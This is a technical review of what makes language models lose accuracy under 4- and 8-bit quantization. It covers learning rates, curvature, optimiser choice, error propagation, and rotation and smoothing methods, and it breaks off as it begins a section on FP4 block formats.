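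They also trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters using Kumar's cosine schedule, and the error grew with the amount of training text, as Kumar's team had found. With a WSD schedule, the error stopped growing in the 160-million-parameter model but still grew, more slowly, in the 70-million-parameter model.

The *peak* learning rate, the highest reached during training, had a larger effect, and higher peaks led to smaller quantization errors. Models with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 predicted text about equally well in full precision, but the model with the higher peak did better when quantized to 3 and 4 bits. The researchers found the same order when they trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model at four different peak rates, on 250 billion tokens before the decay and 50 billion during it.

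*Weight averaging* can replace the final decay. It averages each weight over several recent checkpoints, which smooths out the random movements that a high learning rate causes. In the 160-million-parameter model, Catalan-Tatjer's team averaged five checkpoints taken 500 steps apart. The averaged model was worse than models with a normal decay in full precision, but it could match or beat them after 3-bit quantization.

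Averaging also helps after a decay. The Allen Institute made its three larger OLMo2 models by averaging several versions that had each gone through the final decay on different data. Each averaged model had a lower 3-bit error than any of its component versions.

The learning rate at the end of training isn't a complete explanation either. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a high peak gave better predictions and a smaller 4-bit error than a WSD schedule with a lower peak, although both ended at very low rates. Earlier training must therefore affect the weights too.

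### A sharper loss surface

Catalan-Tatjer's proposed explanation concerns how quickly a model's loss rises when its weights change. If w stands for the weights of a well-trained model and e for a small change to them, then

loss(w + e) ≈ loss(w) + ½ eᵀHe

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss. A small step away from a minimum raises the loss sharply in directions of high curvature but only slightly in directions of low curvature.

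With independent rounding errors of variance s²/12, where s is the step, the expected increase in loss is

s²/24 × trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of the curvatures for all the individual weights. Doubling the curvature doubles the quantization loss. Going from 4 to 3 bits with absmax makes the step 7/3 times as wide, so the loss should increase by a factor of 5.4. Kumar's formula gives the same factor, although the close match may be partly luck, because GPTQ's errors are not independent.

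The learning rate limits how sharply curved a valley the weights can settle in. In a valley with curvature h, each step of simple gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h is greater than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time and leave the valley. They can therefore settle only where the curvature is below about 670 at a rate of 0.003, or about 6,700 at a rate of 0.0003. These numbers don't carry over to real training, which uses Adam and noisy gradients, but they illustrate how lowering the rate can let a model settle in a sharper valley.

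Measurements on the 160-million-parameter model fit this explanation. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, much like the quantization error. Models with higher peak learning rates ended with lower curvature. GPTQ moved their weights further than those of models with lower peak rates, but their loss increased less.

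These measurements show only that curvature and quantization error rise together. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by reducing the curvature directly, using *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), and checking whether the error falls. At each training step, SAM temporarily moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, SAM reduced the 4-bit quantization loss from 0.14 to 0.08. With more training text, it reduced the quantization loss by a factor of two to three.

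SAM doubles the computation per step, so Watts and colleagues also tested using it only at the end of training. They took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion. Before quantization, its average benchmark score was 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without, but with SAM it lost 40% less performance when quantized to 4 bits.

The benefit was smaller in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), where 4-bit quantization raised the perplexity of Pythia-70M by 11.1% after ordinary training with AdamW and by about 10.4% after sharpness-aware training.

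### The collapse of Pythia-160M in 4 bits

Armstrong's title, *When Flat Minima Fail*, suggests evidence against the curvature explanation. Armstrong applied plain 4-bit rounding, with a separate scale for every 128 weights, to all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, and also tested 8-bit rounding. The table shows six of the checkpoints.

| Training step | Learning rate, share of maximum | Full-precision perplexity | Rise in 4 bits | Rise in 8 bits |
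|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91% | 35.7 | 9.1% | 0.04% |
| 70,000 | 57% | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% |
| 77,000 | 50% | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 120,000 | 16% | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

The 4-bit model collapses over the second half of training, while the full-precision model gets only slightly worse. Armstrong argues that the collapse begins when full-precision perplexity stops improving, around step 77,000, and not when the learning rate becomes low, since the rate is still half its maximum at that point. On this view, further updates no longer improve the model but keep moving its weights to values that 4-bit rounding represents badly.

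The timing doesn't rule out the learning rate as a cause. The rate falls throughout this period, and quantization loss grows fastest when the rate is lowest. The amount of training text also grows, and the text begins to repeat at about step 98,000. A single training run can't separate these explanations.

The 8-bit loss grew about sevenfold after step 77,000, although Armstrong describes 8-bit quantization as immune and concludes that the problem is specific to the coarse 4-bit grid. The loss stayed small because 8-bit quantization divides the range into 255 steps instead of 15. Each step is 17 times narrower, so the curvature formula predicts a loss 289 times smaller. At the final checkpoint, the increase in log perplexity was about 230 times smaller in 8 bits than in 4, which roughly matches the prediction. The ratio is approximate because the two tests group the weights differently.

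Armstrong states that a model can have almost no curvature and still fail when quantized to 4 bits, but doesn't report measuring curvature. Armstrong did measure the excess kurtosis of the weights, which fell from 27.9 to 3.3 between step 87,000 and the end of training. Growing weight outliers therefore don't explain the collapse.

A second experiment restarted training from step 70,000 with different schedules and continued for 30,000 steps. With the original cosine schedule, the 4-bit loss averaged 12.3% over three runs. Repeatedly raising the learning rate to its maximum and lowering it again raised the loss to 16.7%. This result is compatible with the claim that high learning rates help, because each cycle lasted 10,000 steps and the final measurement came at the end of a decay, when Catalan-Tatjer's account also predicts a large error.

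The run with the original schedule is more informative because Pythia's actual training used the same learning rates over the same 30,000 steps, and there the 4-bit loss reached 47%. Armstrong's runs used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million. A falling learning rate was therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The difference may be due to the amount of text or to the batch size. Small batches make the updates noisier, and noise can keep a model out of steep valleys much as a high learning rate does. The small batches also damaged the model, whose full-precision perplexity rose to 44.

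### Does more text still matter?

Catalan-Tatjer's results show that the amount of training text doesn't determine quantization loss by itself, and that formulas fitted to cosine schedules can't be trusted for other schedules. They don't show that the amount of text has no effect, because the main evidence for that is one model with 160 million parameters, trained on at most 625 tokens per parameter with a single, high peak learning rate.

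Springer and colleagues provide evidence for the training-data account. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights rather than quantizing them. Perplexity rose more in models trained on more text, even though the learning rate had been lowered to zero in every run.

Watts and colleagues tested quantization directly, at up to 3,200 tokens per parameter. In their 60-million-parameter models, the 4-bit quantization loss grew strongly between 12 and 192 billion tokens. It grew under both WSD and cosine schedules, so a long period at a constant learning rate doesn't always prevent the increase.

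But Watts's team also changed the peak learning rate. For each model size and amount of text, it chose the rate that gave the best full-precision predictions. The table groups these rates by approximate amount of text.

| Training text | 20M parameters | 60M parameters | 150M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 billion tokens | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 24 to 32 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
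| 48 to 64 billion | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 96 to 120 billion | | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| 192 billion | | 0.0003 | |

The best learning rate falls as the amount of text grows. However, the researchers tried only lower rates at each increase in text, relying on earlier findings that the optimum falls, so their search was unlikely to find otherwise. When they kept the text at 192 billion tokens and raised the peak rate to 0.003, ten times the best rate, the 4-bit loss shrank. Some of the growth that Watts's team saw with more text may therefore come from the lower rates.

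The two causes usually occur together because developers who train on more text tend to choose a lower learning rate, which gives the best full-precision model but also makes the model more sensitive to rounding. They can separate the two with changes such as a higher peak rate or a shorter decay, if they accept slightly worse full-precision predictions. Watts and colleagues found that decaying the rate over the last 10% of training instead of the last 20% reduced the 4-bit loss, although 20% was better for the unquantized model.

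Model size affects the best learning rate less than the amount of training text does. At 24 to 32 billion tokens, the same rate was best for all three model sizes, and elsewhere in the table the larger models needed a somewhat lower one. If this holds for models with billions of parameters, a developer who gives a larger model proportionally more text will also tend to train it at a lower rate. The larger model could then lose more from 4-bit quantization even if its size alone made it more robust.

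## Six optimisers compared (2025): outlier size fails to predict the loss

Besides a learning rate, developers choose an optimiser, which determines the direction each training step moves the weights. Vlassis and colleagues trained the same models with six optimisers, then rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits (W4A4), a setting in which outliers should do the most harm. Muon left the smallest outliers, but rounding degraded its model more than most of the others, while the model trained with Shampoo had the largest outliers and degraded the least.

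### Training to the same prediction error

AdamW adjusts each weight's step separately, while Muon and Scion update each matrix as a whole, with a step of about equal size in every direction. Shampoo, SOAP and PSGD track how the gradients in a matrix vary together and use this to reshape the step.

The models have 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, follow the OLMo2 design, and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For each size, Vlassis and colleagues found the lowest loss that every optimiser could reach, and quantized the checkpoints that had reached that loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, that loss was 2.57, a perplexity of about 13. The checkpoints at each size had very similar accuracy before quantization, so differences within a row of the table below come mainly from the rounding.

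The researchers quantized the models with plain absmax, using one scale for each token's activations and one for each row of weights. The table gives the quantized models' average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33%. The researchers trained the largest models with only three of the optimisers.

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | Shampoo | PSGD | Scion | SOAP |
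|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 40.23 | 41.88 | 40.84 | 42.69 | 42.44 | 43.36 |
| 125M | 45.15 | 45.23 | 45.68 | 47.39 | 46.04 | 46.35 |
| 350M | 49.23 | 47.42 | 53.93 | 50.09 | 49.80 | 49.08 |
| 500M | 55.17 | 50.60 | 55.65 | 54.01 | 52.14 | 50.91 |
| 760M | 59.22 | 50.00 | 59.26 | 52.11 | 53.74 | 46.22 |
| 1.5B | 62.51 | 47.75 | 63.88 | | | |

With Muon, the accuracy of the quantized models peaks at 500 million parameters and then falls, although the unquantized models keep improving. In 4 bits, the model with 1.5 billion parameters does about as well as the one with 350 million. So the accuracy lost to quantization must grow with model size over this range.

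With AdamW and Shampoo, the quantized models' accuracy rises with each increase in model size. This doesn't prove that larger models lose less accuracy to quantization, because the unquantized models improve too. But a researcher would conclude that larger models are much harder to quantize if they trained only with Muon, and would see no sign of it if they trained only with Shampoo.

Small models are a poor guide to larger ones in this study. AdamW has the lowest score of the six optimisers at 50 and 125 million parameters, but nearly the highest at 760 million. Shampoo's lead over Muon is half a point at 125 million and 16 points at 1.5 billion. The trends could change again in larger models, and all the models in the study are well below the 6.7 billion parameters at which Dettmers and colleagues reported their phase shift. They were also trained on far less text for their size than Llama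 3 8B was.

Developers still have good reasons to choose Muon. In separate runs tuned for the best full-precision result, it had the highest accuracy of the six optimisers for models with 500 million parameters or more. At the largest size, its training steps took less than 2% longer than AdamW's. Shampoo's steps took 27% longer and needed more memory.

### Larger outliers, higher accuracy

Of the six optimisers that Vlassis and colleagues compared, Muon produced the models with the lowest max-to-median ratio and Shampoo those with the highest. If outliers determined the loss, Muon's models should have lost the least and Shampoo's the most.

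Across the six models with 760 million parameters, quantized accuracy had a correlation of 0.62 with the max-to-median ratio and 0.70 with kurtosis, so models with larger outliers tended to be more accurate after quantization. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The data therefore do not show that outliers help, but they also do not support the idea that outliers explain the ranking.

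Part of the reason may be that 4-bit rounding is coarse. Absmax with 4 bits rounds a value to zero if the largest value in its group is more than 14 times as big. Once the max-to-median ratio passes 14, at least half the values in the vector become zero, and a higher ratio can only affect the rest. Muon's ratio was roughly 60 to 100 across the learning rates in the study, while AdamW's and Shampoo's could exceed 1,000. All of these far exceed 14, so Muon's smaller outliers may have brought little benefit.

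The researchers also measured outliers only in the output of the last transformer block. This output is relevant because OLMo2 normalises the output of each block instead of its input, so large values in the residual stream reach the next matrix multiplication at full size. But the 760-million-parameter model has 17 blocks, and the optimisers might rank differently in the other 16. The result is strong evidence against using this single measurement to predict the loss, but weaker evidence that outliers play no role.

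### Inherited error and new error

Vlassis and colleagues looked for an explanation in the way errors travel through the model. They divided it into small modules, such as a matrix multiplication, a normalisation layer or the addition of a block's output to the residual stream. If h is the correct vector after a module and Δh is the error in the quantized model, the relative squared error is

R = ‖Δh‖² / ‖h‖²

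The error has two parts, Δh = a + b. Part a comes from the module's input, which earlier rounding has already changed. Part b comes from rounding in the module itself. (The size of each part depends slightly on which change one makes first, so the researchers averaged both orders.) Squaring the sum gives three terms:

R = A + B + C

A = ‖a‖² / ‖h‖², the error inherited from earlier modules

B = ‖b‖² / ‖h‖², the error this module adds

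C = 2(a · b) / ‖h‖², the interaction between them

Suppose h has length 10, the inherited error has length 3 and the new error has length 1. Then A is 0.09 and B is 0.01. If the two errors are at right angles, C is zero and R is 0.10. If they point the same way, their sum has length 4, so R is 0.16 and C is 0.06. If they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel and R is 0.04.

The *gain* of a module is the factor by which it amplifies the relative error that reaches it:

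G = A after the module / R before the module

A matrix multiplication has a gain above 1 if it stretches the error more than the useful signal. For example, a matrix might double the first entry of a vector and leave the second unchanged. If the signal is (0, 10) and the error is (1, 0), R rises from 0.01 to 0.04, a gain of 4. If the signal is (10, 0) and the error is (0, 1), R falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, a gain of 0.25. The gains differ because the signal and error point in different directions, even though the weights and the size of the incoming error are the same.

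In the trained models, the direction of the error relative to the weights accounted for almost all of the gain in matrix multiplications. Rounding barely changed the matrices' spectral norms. Muon had the highest gain in these layers, and AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Vlassis and colleagues suggest that this is why Muon's models degrade so badly despite their small outliers. They don't explain why Muon has a high gain. One possibility is that its updates, which are about equally large in every direction, leave fewer weak directions in which an error could shrink.

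The next table compares the final value of R at 760 million parameters with accuracy after quantization. The values of R are averages that leave out the largest 1%.

| Optimiser | R at the output | Accuracy in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 0.168 | 59.26% |
| AdamW | 0.230 | 59.22% |
| Scion | 0.265 | 53.74% |
| PSGD | 0.299 | 52.11% |
| Muon | 0.569 | 50.00% |
| SOAP | 0.911 | 46.22% |

The two rankings match exactly, and the correlation is −0.89. However, R at the output has limited value as a predictor because it already measures the damage. To calculate it, one has to quantize the model and compare its activations with the originals, and by then one could just test the model's accuracy.

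The decomposition is more useful for finding where the damage comes from. In nearly every module, the inherited part A made up most of R, while B and C were small. Vlassis and colleagues conclude that a measure of outliers may predict the error that one layer adds but miss most of the total error.

A can dominate without any amplification, so its dominance alone doesn't show that amplification matters. In a chain of 100 modules that each add the same error and amplify nothing, the last module inherits 99% of the final error. An outlier that causes a large rounding error in an early layer would count towards B there and towards A in every later layer. The differences in gain between optimisers are better evidence, since they show that models can pass on very different amounts of the same incoming error.

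### How gains compound with depth

Even a gain slightly above 1 has a large effect over many layers. The table uses the formula that Zhou and colleagues used for Qwen3, in which each layer multiplies R by its gain and adds new error. Here every layer adds B = 0.001, and the interactions cancel out.

| Gain per layer | R after 10 layers | R after 20 layers | R after 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
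| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0.443 |

With a gain of 0.9, old errors fade and extra layers hardly matter, but with a gain of 1.1, going from 20 to 40 layers multiplies the error by nearly eight. By comparison, doubling the largest value in every group would double the rounding steps and multiply B, and therefore R, by four. A deeper model could thus be harder to quantize than a shallow one even if its outliers were no larger. Since developers usually add layers when they make a model bigger, this could look like an effect of parameter count.

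Real gains are much less regular than in this example and vary by orders of magnitude between modules. R rises and falls through the network, although it generally increases with depth. Zhou and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3 models amplified errors less than the smaller ones, so added depth doesn't have to make the total worse.

Vlassis and colleagues did not vary depth alone, but two of their model sizes have the same width (1,536) and different depths. The models with 350 million parameters have 11 blocks, and those with 500 million have 17. Quantized accuracy is higher at the larger size with all six optimisers. However, the training text also increases from 6 to 10 billion tokens, and the unquantized models improve too. These figures could therefore hide a larger loss from quantization, though they show no collapse from the extra layers.

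From 500 to 760 million parameters, accuracy falls by 0.6 points with Muon, 1.9 with PSGD and 4.7 with SOAP. Extra layers can't be the reason, because both sizes have 17 blocks. Width, which grows to 1,920, training text or the choice of learning rate must have made the larger models more fragile, perhaps by raising their gains. Muon's accuracy drops further at 1.5 billion parameters, where the number of blocks rises to 25, but width and training text increase there too.

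All of these models also share one architecture. The position of the normalisation layers affects how errors propagate, so a Llama-style model, which normalises the input to each block, could have quite different gains.

### Why Muon succeeded in Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Muon's poor result seems to contradict *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, in which Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model that tolerates 4-bit quantization. After quantization, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The Muon model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model.

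However, Park's team combined Muon with two changes to the architecture, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that Muon's effect has to be separated from theirs. Smaller training runs on 100 billion tokens make this partly possible. The *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* project page (2025) lists results for two models without the architectural changes, one trained with Adam and the other with Muon. The tests rounded weights, activations and the stored keys and values to 4 bits.

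| Optimiser | Excess kurtosis | Plain rounding: score | Plain rounding: perplexity | With rotation: score | With rotation: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 26.8 | 80,000 | 26.9 | 30,000 |
| Muon | 361.35 | 26.3 | 800,000 | 33.1 | 24.8 |

Under plain rounding, both models collapse, and the Muon model has the worse perplexity. Vlassis and colleagues used the same kind of rounding, and both studies find that Muon reduces outliers without making the model more robust to it.

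Muon's advantage appears only with a *Hadamard rotation*, which mixes the feature dimensions before rounding so that a large value spreads across all of them. A matching change to the weights keeps the full-precision output the same. Rotation gets the Muon model working again, but not the Adam model. Shrinking outliers may therefore help only if something else removes what remains, either a rotation or, in the full recipe, the changes to normalisation and embeddings.

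The studies disagree more about Adam. Park's Adam model has a perplexity in the tens of thousands after plain rounding, while the AdamW model of about the same size in the six-optimiser comparison still scores 62.51%, far above guessing. Park's models used a different architecture and trained on at least three times as much text. Their stored keys and values were also rounded. Any of these differences could have made Adam look worse, and Muon better by comparison.

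Results from quantization-aware training support the idea that Muon's problem lies in its combination with plain rounding. Vlassis and colleagues also trained their models with simulated 4-bit weights and activations, using a method that applies a Hadamard rotation before rounding. At 1.5 billion parameters, Muon's accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with ordinary training on the same amount of text, compared with drops of 1.1 points for AdamW and 0.8 for Shampoo. Despite the larger drop, Muon's final score of 67.08% was slightly higher than AdamW's 66.82%. The drop in accuracy did not grow steadily with model size for any of the three. The weights had adapted to the rounding in these runs, so the results can't be attributed to the rotation alone.

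Muon offers no clear benefit in this kind of training either. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) compared it with AdamW at very low precision and found that Muon gave similar or slightly worse perplexity and larger oscillations in some layers, as weights moved back and forth across rounding thresholds.

Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) originally reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Muon made it more robust to 4-bit weights than fine-tuning it with Adam. According to their later correction, the training software had replaced both optimisers with AdamW, so the experiment never compared them.

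The results for SOAP also seem to conflict, but model size may explain why. He and colleagues found that SOAP greatly reduced outliers in OPT-125M and removed most of the 8-bit loss, even without their Outlier Protected block. SOAP also beats AdamW by 1.2 points in the 4-bit comparison at 125 million parameters. It falls behind only in the larger models, trailing AdamW by 13 points at 760 million.

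### Higher learning rates, larger outliers and smaller losses

Vlassis and colleagues found that a higher learning rate raised the max-to-median ratio in the 760-million-parameter model with every optimiser. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, however, found that higher peak learning rates reduce quantization loss. These results would conflict only if a higher ratio always meant a larger loss, and the six-optimiser comparison casts doubt on that assumption. Vlassis and colleagues did not report how the learning rate affects accuracy after quantization.

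The experiments also differ in what they round. Catalan-Tatjer's team mainly used GPTQ, which leaves the activations in 16 bits. If higher learning rates help by leading to a flatter region of the loss, as that team suggests, larger activation outliers are unlikely to offset the benefit when the activations aren't rounded. In W4A4, which rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits, the outliers would work against that benefit.

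He and colleagues' 8-bit tests on OPT-125M, which also rounded activations, hint at how that competition might turn out. Raising the learning rate and removing dropout together more than doubled kurtosis without increasing the loss, but the results varied too much to be conclusive. Settling the question would require training one model at several learning rates, with everything else fixed, and quantizing each version both ways.

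## How very large models are run in 8 and 4 bits

Developers who want to run a finished model cheaply can't retrain it with another optimiser or learning rate, so they look for better ways to round it. Their results are also evidence of why rounding reduces accuracy. If a method deals only with outliers and the quantized model recovers its accuracy, outliers must have caused most of the loss.

LLM.int8() meets this condition in 8 bits, but its separate 16-bit multiplication adds time. Xiao and colleagues found that LLM.int8() almost always ran more slowly than the unquantized model. They designed SmoothQuant to do the whole multiplication in 8 bits.

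### Smoothing the activations

SmoothQuant uses the smoothing that restored BLOOM-176B's accuracy, dividing each activation dimension j and multiplying the matching row of weights by the factor

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

where max|Xⱼ| is the largest activation in that dimension on some sample text, and max|Wⱼ| is the largest weight that multiplies it. The setting α determines how much of the difficulty moves from the activations to the weights.

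Suppose a layer has two dimensions whose largest activations are 1 and 64, and the largest weight in each row is 1. With α = 0.5, the smoothing factors are 1 and 8. Dividing a token's activations of 0.7 and 64 by these factors gives 0.7 and 8. Before smoothing, the 8-bit step is 0.50, and 0.7 is rounded to 0.50. After smoothing, the step is 0.063, and 0.7 is rounded to 0.69. But the largest weight grows from 1 to 8, so the steps for the weights can become eight times as wide. With α = 1, the largest activation in both dimensions would be 1, but the largest weight would be 64.

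Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked on OPT-175B. The table shows the model's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| OPT-175B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 66.9% | 10.99 |
| Plain 8 bits | 35.5% | 93,080 |
| SmoothQuant, three versions | 66.4 to 66.8% | 11.11 to 11.17 |

SmoothQuant rounds every input to these multiplications to 8 bits, including the outliers, and still recovers nearly all the accuracy. The outliers therefore didn't need higher precision, and almost all the loss came from large and small dimensions sharing a scale. This is stronger evidence than the result of LLM.int8(), which kept the outliers in 16 bits.

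Smoothing also works on MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which averaged 73.1% on four tests both in 16 bits and in smoothed 8 bits. Xiao and colleagues give no result for plain rounding of this model, so it isn't clear how much smoothing helped. In Meta's first Llama series, smoothed 8-bit quantization raised perplexity by at most 0.5% at every size from 7 to 65 billion parameters.

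### Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) compared three formats on the Llama 3.1 models: 8-bit integer weights and activations, FP8 weights and activations, and 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations.

FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format whose values lie closer together near zero, so a large value causes less rounding error in the small ones that share its scale. In the common version, with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, the activations 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8 are rounded to 0.50, −1.21 and 0.80 when they share a scale with a 60. These errors are much smaller than with 8-bit integers.

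The next table shows what share of its 16-bit score each model kept on an easier and a harder collection of tests. The scoring for the harder collection subtracts the score expected from guessing.

| Parameters | FP8, easier | FP8, harder | 8-bit integers, easier | 8-bit integers, harder | 4-bit weights, easier | 4-bit weights, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 99.3% | 101.2% | 100.3% | 101.5% | 98.7% | 96.1% |
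| 70B | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 405B | 100.1% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |

FP8 barely reduces accuracy at any model size. With 8-bit integers, the two larger models lose slightly more accuracy than the smallest, while with 4-bit weights the loss shrinks as the models grow. Rounding activations to integers may still be a little harder in large Llama models, but the effect is tiny compared with OPT's collapse. Random tokens were good enough to calibrate the 8-billion-parameter model, but the larger models needed better text, and only the 70-billion-parameter model needed smoothing.

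Among the reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from Qwen and Llama, the smallest loses the most from quantization. Kurtić and colleagues found that 8-bit integers lowered the score by 3.1% at 1.5 billion parameters and by at most 0.6% from 7 to 70 billion.

Careless quantization can make a large model seem more sensitive to reduced precision than it is. Kurtić's team cites an earlier evaluation in which the 8-bit integer version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 10 points below the FP8 version on the harder tests. Tuning the quantization reduced the gap to less than a point.

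### A 70-billion-parameter exception

Llama 3 70B needed special treatment because of its weights, according to *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* (Qin, 2024). Rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered accuracy considerably, even with activations left in 16. In the first block, the matrix that produces the attention values contains weights as large as 93, compared with a maximum of 0.05 in Llama 3 8B and 0.07 in Llama 2 70B.

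The large weights are in a few input dimensions of the first blocks, where they widen the rounding steps for all the weights that share their scale. When Qin gave each group of 1,024 weights its own scale in 15 of the model's 560 matrices, accuracy returned to about the 16-bit level.

Kurtić's team describes smoothing as moving difficulty from the activations to the weights, which seems to conflict with Qin's diagnosis. But the formula can also move difficulty from the weights to the activations, because a very large weight makes sⱼ small, which shrinks the weights in that row and enlarges the activations. Smoothing's success on this model therefore fits either explanation, and Qin's test with unrounded activations is better evidence for deciding between them.

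Size can't be the cause, since Qin found no such weights in Llama 3.1 405B. Other large models, including Qwen2-72B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, typically lost less than 1% of their accuracy with the same 8-bit method.

### Rotating the outliers away

Smoothing doesn't shrink outliers enough for 4-bit quantization. In the two-dimensional example, the smoothed value of 8 gives a 4-bit step of 1.14, so anything below 0.57 still rounds to zero. Stronger smoothing would only make the weights harder to quantize. *DFRot* (2024) also criticizes scaling for transferring outliers to the weights and failing to find a good balance when the outliers are very large.

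Rotation, the method that got Park's Muon model working in 4 bits, mixes the dimensions instead. It multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQᵀ = I, and the weights by Qᵀ:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. For four dimensions, one such matrix replaces the activations x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ with

first new value = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 2

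second new value = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄) / 2

third new value = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) / 2

fourth new value = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄) / 2

It turns the activations (0.9, −0.6, 0.7, 10) into (5.5, −3.9, −5.2, 5.4). The table shows what happens to them in 4 bits.

| Method | Step | Values recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Without rotation | 1.43 | 1.43, 0, 0, 10 |
| With rotation, then rotated back | 0.79 | 0.79, −0.79, 0.79, 10.21 |

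Rotation reduces the total squared error from 1.13 to 0.10. The 10 is no longer exact, but the three small values are not lost. The benefit grows with the number of dimensions, because a single value v contributes only v/√d to each of d coordinates. With 4,096 dimensions, a value of 60 contributes less than 1 to each coordinate.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to whole Llama models. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result once the learned gains have been moved into the next weight matrix. Most of the rotation can therefore be built into the weights before the model runs. The feed-forward block is an exception because its non-linear function would give a different result on rotated inputs. There the model rotates the long vector at run time, just before the last matrix multiplication.

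*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains the rotation on 800 text samples instead of choosing it at random. The training aims to reduce the quantized model's prediction error and does not change the original weights. The next table gives results for Llama 2 with weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits. The two studies used different sets of tests.

| Llama 2 | 16-bit perplexity | Rise with QuaRot | Accuracy points lost, QuaRot | Accuracy points lost, SpinQuant |
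|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.47 | 0.63 (12%) | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 13B | 4.88 | 0.52 (11%) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 70B | 3.32 | 0.47 (14%) | 1.1 | 1.7 |

With plain 4-bit rounding and no rotation, all three models score 35 to 37% on SpinQuant's tests, compared with 67 to 73% in 16 bits. Outliers must therefore account for most of the drop at every size.

The remaining gap shrinks with model size on some measures but not others. Larger models lose less accuracy with QuaRot, and their perplexity rises less in absolute terms. But the largest model has the biggest percentage rise in perplexity, and accuracy loss with SpinQuant is smallest at 13 billion parameters.

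For Llama 3, the choice of rotation can reverse the comparison between sizes. Liu and Zhao's team tested both methods with plain rounding of the rotated weights:

| Llama 3 | 16 bits | QuaRot, 4 bits | SpinQuant, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 69.6% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| 70B | 74.5% | 41.3% | 70.1% |

With QuaRot, Llama 3 70B loses 33 points and the 8B model loses 11. With SpinQuant, they lose 4.4 and 5.5. Ashkboos and colleagues, using GPTQ for the weights, also saw a much larger loss at 70 billion parameters, where perplexity rose from 2.86 to 6.66, than at 8 billion, where it rose from 6.14 to 8.16. A better rotation of the same weights removes most of the difference between the two sizes, so testing only random rotations would make the larger model seem far more fragile.

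Outliers do not fully explain accuracy in 4 bits, even though rotation succeeds. In Llama 2 7B, a random rotation lowers the kurtosis of individual activations, the usual measure of outliers, from over 200 in many layers to about 3, the value for a normal distribution. Yet when Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried 100 random rotations, the best gave an accuracy 13 points higher than the worst, so something other than kurtosis must determine how well each rotation works. This spread is also a reason to distrust differences of a few points between model sizes when each model got only one random rotation.

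Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeQuant* that compressing the weights of a mixture-of-experts model can also cause errors by changing which experts a token goes to. Their method therefore penalises changes in routing as well as errors in the output.

### Blocks of 16 or 32 values

Newer chips have hardware support for giving each small block of neighbouring values its own scale, which can limit the damage from outliers. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two main formats for this.

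| Format | Values per block | Scale | Bits per value, including scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | a power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | an FP8 number | 4.5 |

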